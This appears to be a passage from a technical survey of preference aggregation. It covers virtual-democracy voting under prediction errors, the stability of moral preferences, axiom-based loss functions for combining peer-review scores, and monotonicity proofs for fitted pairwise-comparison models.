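Choosing recipients at random was enough to spread the food evenly, with a Gini index of 32. The voting models also spread it evenly, while sending more food to poorer areas over slightly shorter distances. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours, so part of the improvement might disappear in use. In the working system, a dispatcher sees the twelve organisations that the models rank highest and makes the choice.

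### Why the Borda count survives prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues call this arrangement *virtual democracy*, in which software learns each person's preferences and then votes on their behalf on each decision. The Moral Machine's averaging had made the choice of voting rule irrelevant, but here each person's model votes separately, so the charity has to pick a rule. Ideally the charity would ask the stakeholders themselves about every donation, so Kahng and colleagues look for a rule that is *robust* to prediction errors, meaning that it is likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

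Kahng and colleagues describe the software's errors with the *Mallows model*. Each voter has a true ranking, which may differ from everyone else's. The software predicts a given ranking with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs that this ranking and the voter's true ranking order differently, and φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ is near 0 the predictions are nearly always perfect, and when φ is 1 they are random. Researchers more often use this model for voters who all perceive one true ranking imperfectly, but Kahng and colleagues apply it only to the software's mistakes. They argue that the model suits these mistakes because the software learns from pairs and its accuracy is measured on pairs.

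Under this model, most mistakes concern close calls. The software swaps two neighbours in a voter's ranking with probability φ/(1 + φ), and swaps distant alternatives less often. It keeps a voter's first choice above the alternative in place κ with probability

$$\beta = \frac{\kappa}{1-\varphi^{\kappa}} - \frac{\kappa-1}{1-\varphi^{\kappa-1}}.$$

For κ = 2 this reduces to 1/(1 + φ). The food-rescue accuracy of about 90% is an average over near and distant pairs, so the corresponding κ is unknown. Kahng and colleagues prove a guarantee for any value of κ.

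Their theorem concerns two alternatives whose true Borda scores differ by at least 2s points per voter. For any accuracy β above one half and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that if s ≥ Tκ log κ, the Borda count on the predicted rankings orders the two correctly with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters.

The proof uses a known property of the Mallows model. The chance that an alternative rises by s or more places in one voter's predicted ranking is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound holds for falling. Since prediction errors are independent across voters, the chance that an alternative's average score is wrong by s or more points shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, once s is large enough. Two alternatives whose average scores start 2s points apart can change places only if the higher score falls by at least s or the lower one rises by at least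 s.

### How predicted votes lose a majority

Majorities have no such protection, as an example with three alternatives shows. Of every 100 voters, 52 rank them a, b, c and 48 rank them b, c, a. The software correctly predicts the order of two alternatives that are adjacent in a voter's ranking 90% of the time, so φ is 1/9, and it puts the voter's first and last choices in the right order 98% of the time. The table gives the expected numbers per 100 voters.

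| | True votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 52 | 47.8 |
| a over c | 52 | 55.7 |
| b over c | 100 | 90.0 |
| Borda total of a | 104 | 103.5 |
| Borda total of b | 148 | 142.2 |
| Borda total of c | 48 | 54.3 |

The true majorities give the ranking a, b, c, and the predicted majorities give b, a, c. The 52 voters who prefer a to b rank them next to each other, so the software mispredicts 10% of these voters' preferences between the two, and a loses 5.2 votes. The other 48 put b first and a last, so the software makes few mistakes about them and a gains only 1.0. A larger electorate would not help, because the errors would still take more votes from a than they give it. The Borda order is b, a, c under both the true and the predicted votes, and no total changes by more than about six points out of a possible 200.

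In this example the software reverses any majority for a over b of up to 54.5%. It can reverse much larger majorities when there are many alternatives. If the software is 90% accurate when it compares a voter's first and tenth choices, then φ is about 0.71 and it swaps neighbouring alternatives 42% of the time. With hundreds of alternatives, it could then reverse an 85% majority for a over b if those voters rank a first and b second, and the other 15% rank b first and a last.

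Kahng and colleagues prove the general result with the same construction. For any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives from three upward, they build an electorate whose majorities form a ranking, with every margin a fixed share of the voters. Given enough voters, the predicted majorities almost certainly form a different ranking. Most of the proof shows that the errors do not create a cycle, because pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires nothing when there is one. Every rule that satisfies PMC, including Copeland's, therefore changes its output.

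This counts against requiring PMC when software casts the votes, because the axiom then guarantees agreement with the predicted majorities, which may not be the real ones. But the theorem doesn't make the Borda count a better guide to what the majority wants. In the example, the majority prefers a, but the Borda count puts b first even with perfect predictions. The prediction errors leave that result unchanged and only shift the predicted majorities to match it, so someone who thinks a should win has no reason to prefer the Borda count. Kahng and colleagues also say that their two theorems are not directly comparable, since one uses gaps in Borda points and the other uses majority margins.

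The simulations used 100 voters, 40 alternatives and values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9. In the runs where all true rankings were variations on a single order, the Borda count never reversed a pair for φ up to 0.3. Mistakes became more common as φ rose, but at every value of φ the risk fell quickly as the gap in Borda score grew. The simulations covered only the Borda count, so they don't show how often a PMC rule would make mistakes on ordinary preferences, as opposed to those in the proof.

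The independence assumption is also questionable for the food-rescue models. They all use the same short list of features. If that list omits something stakeholders care about, many models may err in the same direction, and adding up their votes would not remove the error.

Pooling the comparisons would avoid the voting step. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper on axioms that it might also give the charity more accurate estimates, and that their proofs of Pareto efficiency and monotonicity could help justify pooling. But a pooled model would have to weight staff comparisons to reflect the staff's 46% share of the vote, and dispatchers could no longer see how each group ranked a recipient.

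### Whether people give the same answer twice

Virtual democracy assumes that each voter has a true ranking for the software to predict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating some questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the order of patients and features shuffled. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

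On easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, people repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The first patient was chosen in 52.9% of answers. Because individuals switched so often, it is hard to be sure which patient the group favours, but a rule that satisfies PMC would have to treat that margin as decisive.

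People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, 11 to 14 seconds on average compared with 9 or 10, so haste does not seem to explain the switching. They switched most when the two options had similar scores under their own fitted Bradley–Terry model. Random utility models predict this pattern for a single person, so the result supports using them for individuals. But part of the match may be automatic, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted each person's model to data that included the repeated answers.

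Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, removed that overlap by fitting the weights only to pairs that did not repeat, and found the same pattern. Their study was also much larger, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had some advantages over the other. These hard questions are also the most useful for fitting a model, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

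Both studies also compared models fitted to different sessions. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two logistic models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since models of an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule agreed on 89.3%. Models of two different people agreed on 77.7%. Comparing this figure with the 82.7% probably understates how consistent people are, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, so those models contain less random error than the single-session ones.

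Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's answers from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable, and these errors grew over time. Some of these people seemed to answer partly at random. Others came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. The usual noise models don't allow for this change because they assume fixed utilities. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether a person settled on a simpler principle after reflection or was merely tired. In the first case, a model fitted to all the answers mixes the person's old view with their current one. In the second, the earlier answers are the better guide.

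The interviews by Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the question also matters. When one employee of the charity compared pairs of organisations, she gave most weight to travel time, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favoured income and poverty. She eventually kept the model fitted to her comparisons, calling her rule idealistic. A man from one of the recipient organisations chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

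## Choosing a loss function by axioms in peer review, 2018 to 2023

A group studying peer review started from axioms and looked for a loss function that meets them, whereas the researchers discussed so far started from an existing method and asked which axioms it meets. The group's data are numerical scores, not pairwise comparisons, so its theorems do not apply directly to models fitted to comparisons.

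Many conferences ask reviewers to score each paper on several criteria, such as originality and technical quality, and to give an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this *commensuration bias*. In 2013 the organisers of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, tried to prevent it by prescribing how scores should determine recommendations. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. A clearly written but dull paper could qualify, and many reviewers ignored the instructions. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proposed learning from the reviews themselves how criterion scores map to overall recommendations.

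### A family of losses

Reviewer i gives paper a a list of criteria scores x_ia and an overall recommendation y_ia. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that each reviewer's recommendations follow a *monotone* function of the criteria: a paper that scores at least as high on every criterion gets at least as high a recommendation. Their method fits a single monotone function f to everyone's reviews by minimising

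$$L(p,q) = \left\{ \sum_{i} \left[ \sum_{a \in P(i)} |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p \right]^{q/p} \right\}^{1/q},$$

where P(i) is the set of papers that i reviewed, and p and q can be any numbers from 1 to infinity.

The inner sum combines one reviewer's errors across papers, and a higher p gives more weight to the largest errors. Errors of 3 and 4 give that reviewer a loss of 7 if p is 1, 5 if p is 2, and 4 if p is infinite. The outer sum combines the reviewers' losses in the same way, so a higher q gives more weight to the reviewers whom f fits worst. When p equals q, the loss does not depend on who wrote which review. L(2,2) is ordinary least squares. If several functions tie, the method picks the one whose outputs have the smallest sum of squares.

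The fitted function then turns each review's criteria scores into a new recommendation. Fitting a separate function to each reviewer, as the food-rescue project did, would need more data, since very few reviewers handle more than eight papers. Papers have no known true score, so nobody can choose p and q by testing which values are most accurate.

### Three axioms and one survivor

Noothigattu and colleagues state their axioms for a simplified case in which every reviewer reviews every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores. The reviewers differ only in how they map those scores to recommendations.

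- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives it that recommendation too.
- *Efficiency*: list each paper's recommendations from lowest to highest. If a's list is at least as high as b's in every position, f scores a at least as high as b.
- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the outputs closer to their true recommendations by reporting different ones.

They proved that, in this case, L(p,q) satisfies all three axioms if and only if p = q = 1.

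The L(1,1) loss is the sum of all absolute errors. It splits into a separate sum for each paper, which the median recommendation minimises. With an even number of reviewers, the tie rule picks the lower of the two middle values. The medians form a monotone function because each reviewer's recommendations do. Consensus and efficiency follow directly. The loss is also strategyproof. For example, if a reviewer's recommendation is above the median, reporting a higher number leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a lower one can only move it further from the reviewer's opinion.

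Every q above 1 violates strategyproofness. For example, if two reviewers score a paper 6 and 4, the output is 5. If the first reviewer reports 8 instead, the output becomes 6, which is that reviewer's true opinion.

With q = 1 and p infinite, consensus fails. Suppose one reviewer gives two papers 4 and 5, another gives them 6 and 5, and neither paper is better on every criterion. Only each reviewer's largest error counts, so the second paper's output can move away from 5 without increasing the loss, as long as its error is no larger than either reviewer's error on the first. The tie rule then gives both papers 4.5, although both reviewers gave the second paper a 5.

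The remaining values, with q = 1 and p between 1 and infinity, violate efficiency. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this their most counter-intuitive result. Here is a rescaled version of their example for L(2,1), again with neither paper better on every criterion:

| | Paper a | Paper b |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer 3 | 4 | 4 |
| L(2,1) output | 4.51 | 4.61 |

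Paper a has better scores than paper b (4, 4, 8 against 4, 4, 6) but gets the lower output. If reviewer 1 had scored paper a 6 instead of 8, the two papers would have tied at 4.42. Under L(2,1), each reviewer pulls on the pair of outputs with the same total force, divided between the papers according to the errors. Reviewer 1's force was already almost entirely on a, so raising a's score to 8 increases the force on a only slightly, but it reduces the downward force on b by a third. Both outputs therefore rise, but b's rises more.

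The theorem singles out L(1,1) only within this family. A loss that penalizes overshooting a recommendation three times as heavily as undershooting it returns roughly the lower quartile instead of the median. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, this loss meets all three axioms for the same reasons. Excluding it would require a further axiom that high and low scores be treated alike.

### Use at conferences

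Noothigattu and colleagues applied L(1,1) to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They gave each paper the median of its new recommendations and accepted 649 papers, as many as the conference had. Their selection overlapped with the conference's by 79.2%, so about 135 accepted papers would have been replaced. The difference arose partly because the conference's decisions did not follow mechanically from the scores. In a more direct comparison between losses, L(1,1) and least squares chose the same papers 88.0% of the time, a difference of about 78 papers. Changing p mattered less than changing q, as L(1,1) agreed with L(2,1) on 96.1% of papers but with L(1,2) on only 87.5%.

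In the learned function, very bad writing lowered a paper's recommendation and excellent writing raised it, but differences in between had almost no effect. Technical quality and significance had large, roughly linear effects. The average reviewer's recommendations differed from the function's by 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, which Noothigattu and colleagues take as a sign that the function represents the community reasonably well. However, some of the close fit comes from the function's flexibility. Five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations, far more than there were reviews, and when a review cannot be ranked against any other on all criteria, the function reproduces its recommendation exactly.

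Noothigattu and colleagues reply to the worry about overfitting that the function is meant to aggregate opinions, not to predict new ones. In the 2021 version, they also point out that L(1,1) can run on public reviews without revealing who wrote which, because it pools them. But pooling gives a reviewer of eight papers eight times as many terms in the loss as a reviewer of one. Another difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that some reviewers may reach an overall verdict first and then adjust the criteria scores to fit it.

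The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method during final decisions. Gouk and Shah report in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence* that reviewers scored eight criteria, and that in 177 reviews the method's recommendation differed from the reviewer's by at least 2 points out of 10, with a largest gap of 7. The organisers alerted the people overseeing those papers but did not replace the reviewers' recommendations. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) used the L(1,1) loss to measure how much evaluators disagreed about what makes a review good. A higher loss means that they combined the criteria less uniformly.

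### "No Agreement Without Loss"

*No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the AAAI trial and questions whether conferences should use the method at all. Its first objection, which holds even in the simplified case, is that papers with different scores can tie. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, the median is 8 for both. With three reviewers, scores of 3, 1 and 4 tie with scores of 2, 3 and 9 because both have a median of 3.

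They therefore propose a stronger form of efficiency. If a's sorted list is at least as high as b's everywhere and higher somewhere, a must get a strictly higher output than b. They call this consistency, but *strict efficiency* avoids confusion with other uses of that word. L(1,1) violates it, but every loss with p = q > 1 satisfies it, including least squares, which returns the mean in the simplified case.

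Barceló and colleagues then prove that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, strict efficiency and strategyproofness together. Suppose paper a gets a 4 from reviewer 1 and a 6 from reviewer 2, while paper b gets the same score c from both. By consensus, b's output is c. Strict efficiency puts a above b when c is 4 and below b when c is 6. By continuity, both papers have output c for some c between 4 and 6.

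Suppose that reviewer 1 thinks both papers deserve this c, and reviewer 2's scores are as before. If reviewer 1 reports honestly, a has scores of c and 6 while b has c twice, so a's output is above c. If reviewer 1 reports 4 for a instead, both outputs are c, as reviewer 1 wants. With the mean, c is 5, so the honest report gives paper a 5.5 and the false one gives it 5.

Barceló and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the original axioms and the ability to capture what most reviewers agree on. Their axiom is not majority rule, though. In their four-reviewer example, three reviewers rated the papers equally and only one preferred the second. Sorted lists can even contradict a majority:

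| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper a | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Paper b | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4, 6, 8 |

Two of the three reviewers prefer a, but when each paper's scores are sorted, b's score is higher in every position. Strict efficiency therefore requires b to win, and ordinary efficiency forbids a from winning. If the same reviewers had only compared the papers, pairwise majority consistency would put a first. Efficiency treats a 6 from one reviewer as equal to a 6 from another, but comparisons don't show how one reviewer's scores relate to another's.

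### When reviewers disagree about the criteria

Real reviewers also disagree about criteria scores, and Barceló and colleagues show that none of the three original axioms then holds for any finite p and q. Suppose there is one criterion, and reviewer 1 scores paper b at 5 on it and recommends a 7, while reviewer 2 scores paper a at 6 and recommends a 5. No monotone function can reproduce both recommendations, so the fit changes at least one of them, even if everyone recommended a 7 for paper b. This violates consensus, but the method is meant to override recommendations that don't match the reviewer's own criteria scores. Consensus holds again if the axiom covers only papers on which reviewers also agree about the criteria scores. Efficiency also holds for L(1,1) if the better paper must have better criteria scores too.

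Strict efficiency cannot be rescued in this way, as another of their examples shows (with the recommendations shifted up by 3):

| | Criterion score | Recommendation | Fitted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, paper a | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1, paper b | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2, paper a | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2, paper b | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both reviewers rate paper a above paper b on the criterion and in their recommendations, but the papers tie under both L(1,1) and least squares. This failure is more serious than the ties between medians because the reviewers are unanimous.

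Small changes in criteria scores can also have large effects. Suppose two reviewers score paper a at 6 on the only criterion and recommend a 5, while a third scores paper b just below 6 and recommends a 7. Under L(1,1), the two reviews of a outweigh the one of b, and the third reviewer's recommendation drops to 5. If that reviewer scores b just above 6, the 7 stands. In the full example, this moves b's median from 5 to 7. A reviewer can therefore gain a lot by slightly misreporting a criterion score, and the original axiom covered only false recommendations. Barceló and colleagues find the jump particularly disturbing in a method intended to make reviewing less arbitrary. Conferences usually collect whole-number scores, so the smallest misreport is one point, but changing one criterion score by one point can still move a paper's median by two points.

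Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative, only as a proof of concept, that fits a linear function to each reviewer and then combines the coefficients, much as the Moral Machine system averaged people's weights. When p and q are finite and greater than 1, the method is continuous, and it satisfies strict efficiency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer. But it does not satisfy consensus, and the 2017 conference data suggest that reviewers' mappings are not linear.

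### The price of strategyproofness

Least squares satisfies the other two axioms in the simplified case, so only strategyproofness rules it out. Earlier work on regression had also arrived at absolute error because of strategyproofness. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) credits Dekel and colleagues with proving that minimising absolute error, with a suitable tie rule, is *group strategyproof*, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none loses. In that work, each person supplies one number and cares only about the prediction for their own case. Reviewers, however, score several papers, and the guarantee fails once they disagree about criteria.

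*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy a method may lose by being strategyproof. For a linear model with d coefficients, a strategyproof method can guarantee a total squared error of at most d + 1 times the minimum, and no such method can guarantee a smaller factor. With a single number to estimate, the factor is 2. For example, if half the reviewers give a paper 4 and half give it 6, the average squared error is 1 for the mean and 2 for the lower median. Huang and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method, so strategyproofness has some practical value.

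In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) report that several conferences and admissions processes have used the L(1,1) method, but argue that its axioms may be unnecessary when the aim is prediction, as when clinicians assess a patient's risk. They instead minimise squared error with a penalty for departing from a linear function, and choose the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data. On 75,859 reviews from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, the best penalty was zero, which leaves a monotone least-squares fit. Three criteria with four levels each gave only 64 possible combinations, so overfitting was less of a risk than in the 2017 data. Using a simplified model of acceptance, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria in the same way.

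A designer who selects a loss by axioms has to justify the axioms instead of the loss. Strategyproofness leads to the median, and strict efficiency leads to losses such as least squares. The two axioms provably conflict, so the designer has to decide whether manipulation or lost information is the greater danger. Sometimes no suitable loss exists. For pairwise comparisons, Duchi and colleagues had already shown that no convex loss of the usual form recovers the majority order on every dataset without cycles.

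## Pareto efficiency and monotonicity proved for fitted utilities, 2020

Voting theorists first tested statistical estimators against axioms on complete rankings, in which every voter orders all the alternatives. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, studied two rules that pick the alternative most likely to head the true ranking. One assumes that voters' errors follow the Mallows model, with parameter φ, and the other assumes a version of Condorcet's model in which the truth may contain cycles. Both rules satisfy monotonicity, but both violate a form of separability and can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Xia (2016), in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, showed that with m alternatives the Mallows rule always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1) ≤ 1. For three alternatives, φ can be at most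 about 0.62.

The proof of monotonicity is short. If a voter moves c up one place, the votes become 1/φ times as probable under every true ranking headed by c, and their probability grows by at most that factor under any other ranking. This works because one can calculate the probability of each possible true ranking separately. Fitted utilities, by contrast, come from an optimisation in which a single new comparison can change all of them.

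Noothigattu and colleagues took up that harder case in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020).

### When there is a best fit

Each win of x over y adds g(u_x − u_y) to the log-likelihood, where g = log F. Raising u_x or lowering u_y increases this term at the rate g′(u_x − u_y), the slope of g. At the best fit, the sum of these rates over each alternative's wins equals the sum over its losses. F is *log-concave* if g′ never increases as x's lead over y grows, and strictly log-concave if g′ always decreases. Under strict log-concavity, expected wins move the utilities less than upsets do. The logistic and normal functions are strictly log-concave.

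If F is continuous and strictly increasing, a finite best fit exists exactly when, within each group of alternatives linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from every alternative to every other. If F is also strictly log-concave, the fit is unique, up to adding a constant to all utilities, exactly when comparisons link all the alternatives into one group. For example, if people compare a with b and c with d but never compare across the two pairs, adding the same constant to the utilities of c and d doesn't change the likelihood. The two conditions together are equivalent to Ford's condition.

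The existence proof also bounds the fitted utilities. If all utilities are equal, the data from K comparisons have probability 2^(−K), so the best fit cannot include a gap wide enough to make the observed upsets less probable than that. For Condorcet's three crime policies under Bradley–Terry, this keeps the utilities within 13.9 of the reference alternative. A second bound, which applies when each alternative in every pair has beaten the other at least once, reduces this to 2.5. The fitted utilities are 0.25 and −0.11. Another lemma shows that if an alternative has been compared with only one other and each has won at least once, the fit matches the pair's observed win rates exactly.

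Most of this was not new. After a reviewer pointed to Ford's work, Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged in their *Author Response* that Zermelo had already given the conditions for Bradley–Terry, and that Zhao and Xia had given them in 2018 for random utility models in general. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had also proved in 2012 that Ford's condition keeps the estimates bounded when the data are rankings.

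### Pareto efficiency from counts

Since unanimity cannot be inferred from counts, one might instead require that a rank at least as high as b whenever a has beaten b and b has never beaten a. Noothigattu and colleagues reject this condition because of a dataset with three alternatives, in which a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once. The condition would require a to rank at least as high as b, b at least as high as c, and c at least as high as a, so all three would have to tie despite a's 100 wins over b. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a's utility is 4.69 above b's and c's is halfway between them, contrary to both single results.

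Their definition compares the full records of two alternatives. Suppose that

$$n_{ab} > n_{ba}, \qquad n_{ax} > n_{bx} \quad\text{and}\quad n_{xa} < n_{xb} \quad\text{for every other } x.$$

If a beat b more often than it lost to b, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against each of the other alternatives, Pareto efficiency requires a's fitted utility to be at least as high as b's.

If people unanimously prefer a to b, meaning each person's own utility is higher for a, and everyone answers many questions spread evenly over the pairs, each person's counts will almost certainly meet these conditions. Adding the counts preserves the inequalities, so the pooled data meet the conditions too. The definition also covers data without unanimity. In Condorcet's election, Paul beat Jack by 69 votes to 12 and won 40 votes against Peter, while Jack won 21 against Peter, so Paul must rank at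 least as high as Jack.

The proof swaps two utilities. Suppose the conditions hold but the best fit gives b a higher utility than a. Exchange the two utilities and leave the others alone. The log-likelihood changes by

$$\begin{aligned}
&(n_{ab}-n_{ba})\,[\,g(u_b-u_a)-g(u_a-u_b)\,]\\
&+\sum_x (n_{ax}-n_{bx})\,[\,g(u_b-u_x)-g(u_a-u_x)\,]\\
&+\sum_x (n_{xb}-n_{xa})\,[\,g(u_x-u_a)-g(u_x-u_b)\,].
\end{aligned}$$

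Every bracket is positive because g is increasing and u_b exceeds u_a, and the conditions make every difference of counts positive. The swap therefore improves the fit, which contradicts the assumption that the original fit was the best.

For example, suppose a beat b by 6 to 4 and beat x by 7 to 3, while b and x each won five of their ten comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry utility of b were one unit above that of a, swapping the utilities of a and b would raise the log-likelihood by exactly 4, whatever x's utility, making the data about 55 times as probable.

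The proof needs only a strictly increasing F, and it applies to every best fit even if there are several. It allows a and b to tie, but a tie is impossible under Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. If their utilities were equal, a's better record would mean that moving a slightly above b improves the fit. Because the proof swaps the utilities of a and b, it requires each alternative to have its own utility. Ge and colleagues later showed that Pareto efficiency can fail when utilities depend on shared features.

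### Why monotonicity is harder

Noothigattu and colleagues consider monotonicity their main result. Suppose two datasets are identical except that a has more wins over b in the second, and each has a unique best fit, û for the first and ũ for the second. Monotonicity requires that, for every alternative x,

$$\tilde u_a-\tilde u_x \ge \hat u_a-\hat u_x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde u_b-\tilde u_x \le \hat u_b-\hat u_x.$$

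Alternative a must not lose relative to any other alternative, and b must not gain relative to any. The theorem guarantees this if F is strictly increasing, log-concave and differentiable.

The gap between a and b is easily shown not to shrink, but a third alternative, c, complicates the analysis because its utility also moves, as it depends on c's results against both. In one simulation with four alternatives and a Thurstone–Mosteller fit, adding wins of b over c reversed the order of a and d. The theorem allows this because it constrains only the two alternatives in the new comparison.

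For three alternatives, they outline the following argument, with a's utility fixed at zero:

1. *The extra wins cannot raise b.* If b's utility went up, the new fit would explain the extra wins worse than the old one. It would also explain the original data no better, because the old fit was the best for those. So it could not be the best fit for the new data.
2. *The best position for c depends on b's position, but not on the extra wins.* For any value of u_b there is a best value of u_c. Comparisons between a and b do not involve c, so this relationship is the same for both datasets.
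3. *When b falls, the best position for c falls too.* The net force on c is

$$n_{ca}\,g'(u_c)-n_{ac}\,g'(-u_c)+n_{cb}\,g'(u_c-u_b)-n_{bc}\,g'(u_b-u_c).$$

As b's utility falls, c's wins over b become less surprising and its losses to b more surprising. By log-concavity, the upward force on c in the third term shrinks and the downward force in the fourth grows. The net force on c is then downward, so c's utility must fall until the forces cancel again.

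4. *Therefore c falls or stays level relative to a.* Step 1 moves b down, and step 3 moves c down with it.

The mirror-image argument, with b fixed instead, shows that b does not gain on c.

With more alternatives, several can move at once and affect one another. Noothigattu and colleagues suppose that a group of alternatives, V, has risen relative to a, while the rest have not. By step 1, b is not in V. Under the old data, raising V to its new position and leaving the others in place would have made the fit worse. In the new fit, the others have fallen or stayed level, so raising V widens gaps that are already at least as wide as before. By log-concavity, this harms the fit at least as much as it did under the old data, and the extra comparisons do not involve V. Moving V back down would therefore improve the new fit, which is a contradiction.

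Bradley–Terry allows an easier proof, which Noothigattu and colleagues credit to *Paired comparisons analysis*. One version uses the fact that each alternative's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose that, after a's extra wins over b, some alternative c has risen more than a and at least as much as any other. Its utility has not fallen relative to any opponent's, so the model predicts at least as many wins for c in its original games as before. If c is b, the model also predicts a fraction of a win for it in each extra game. But b won none of those games, so its predicted wins now exceed its actual wins, which is impossible. If c is a third alternative, its record has not changed, so its predicted wins cannot have changed either. That requires all its opponents to have risen as much as c, then all their opponents, and so on. Since comparisons link all the alternatives, this chain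 eventually reaches a or b, which gives a contradiction in either case. Therefore no alternative can rise more than a, and by the same reasoning none can fall more than b.

Noothigattu and colleagues say that the published Bradley–Terry proof does not generalise to other models. The version above does generalise if F is strictly log-concave and the proof tracks forces instead of predicted wins. If c's utility has risen most, its wins push it up less than before and its losses push it down more, except against opponents that have risen equally. This argument covers Thurstone–Mosteller, and the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues also covers functions that are log-concave but not strictly so.

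### What happens without log-concavity

Two reviewers wanted to see how monotonicity fails when F is not log-concave. Noothigattu and colleagues agreed that this would be useful but thought it would probably be difficult, because the fit is then harder to compute and may not be unique. A small example can use the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution does. Its distribution function, F(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t)/π, meets all the theorem's other conditions.

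Suppose c beat a twice and lost to a once, b beat c in their only comparison, and a won every comparison with b. The table shows the best fit when a beat b twice and when a beat b ten times.

| Model | Wins of a over b | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 0 | −0.76 | −0.19 |
| Bradley–Terry | 10 | 0 | −2.36 | −0.50 |
| Cauchy | 2 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
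| Cauchy | 10 | 0 | −3.66 | 0.32 |

Under the Cauchy model, option a drops from first place to second when it gains eight more wins over b. This happens because b beat c, and a's extra wins lower b's fitted utility. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss to b would count more against c as b's utility fell, but under Cauchy noise a very surprising result counts less as the gap widens. Once b has fallen far enough, the loss hardly affects c, and c ranks above a because it won two-thirds of their comparisons.

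Monotonicity also depends on F being increasing, which guarantees that a win never pushes the winner down, as it can under least squares.

As with Pareto efficiency, the proof assumes that each alternative has its own utility. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) observes that training a language model to prefer one response to another can make the preferred response less probable. The paper proves only a weaker, local form of monotonicity for such models in general.

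### Objections from the reviewers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Noothigattu and colleagues' paper, published its reviews. Two of the four reviewers objected that the Pareto condition compares raw counts of wins and losses. In one reviewer's example, a beat b in 100 of 101 comparisons. Against x, a won 2 of 102 and b won 1 of 100. Alternative a clearly has the better record, but the condition does not apply because a lost to x 100 times and b lost only 99 times. In the other example, a won 99 of 100 comparisons with x, while b won 10,000 of 100,000. The condition again does not apply, because b has more wins.

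The second of these reviewers suggested comparing ratios or differences instead. Noothigattu and colleagues replied that such an axiom might hold if one first rescaled the counts to give every pair equal weight, though rescaling could cause problems elsewhere. Without rescaling, a version based on win shares fails on the following dataset, where each cell gives the row's wins over the column.

| | over a | over b | over x | over y | Bradley–Terry utility |
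|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 60 | – | 98 | 1.52 |
| b | 0 | – | 40 | 1 | 1.04 |
| a | – | 1 | 1 | 60 | −1.04 |
| y | 40 | 1 | 2 | – | −1.52 |

Alternative a beat b in their only comparison. It also did better than b against both x and y, winning 50% of its comparisons with x to b's 40%, and 60% of those with y to b's 50%. Yet b's fitted utility is more than two units higher than a's. Most of a's comparisons were with y and most of b's were with x, which had beaten y 98 times out of 100, so b's 40% against x counted for far more than a's 60% against y.

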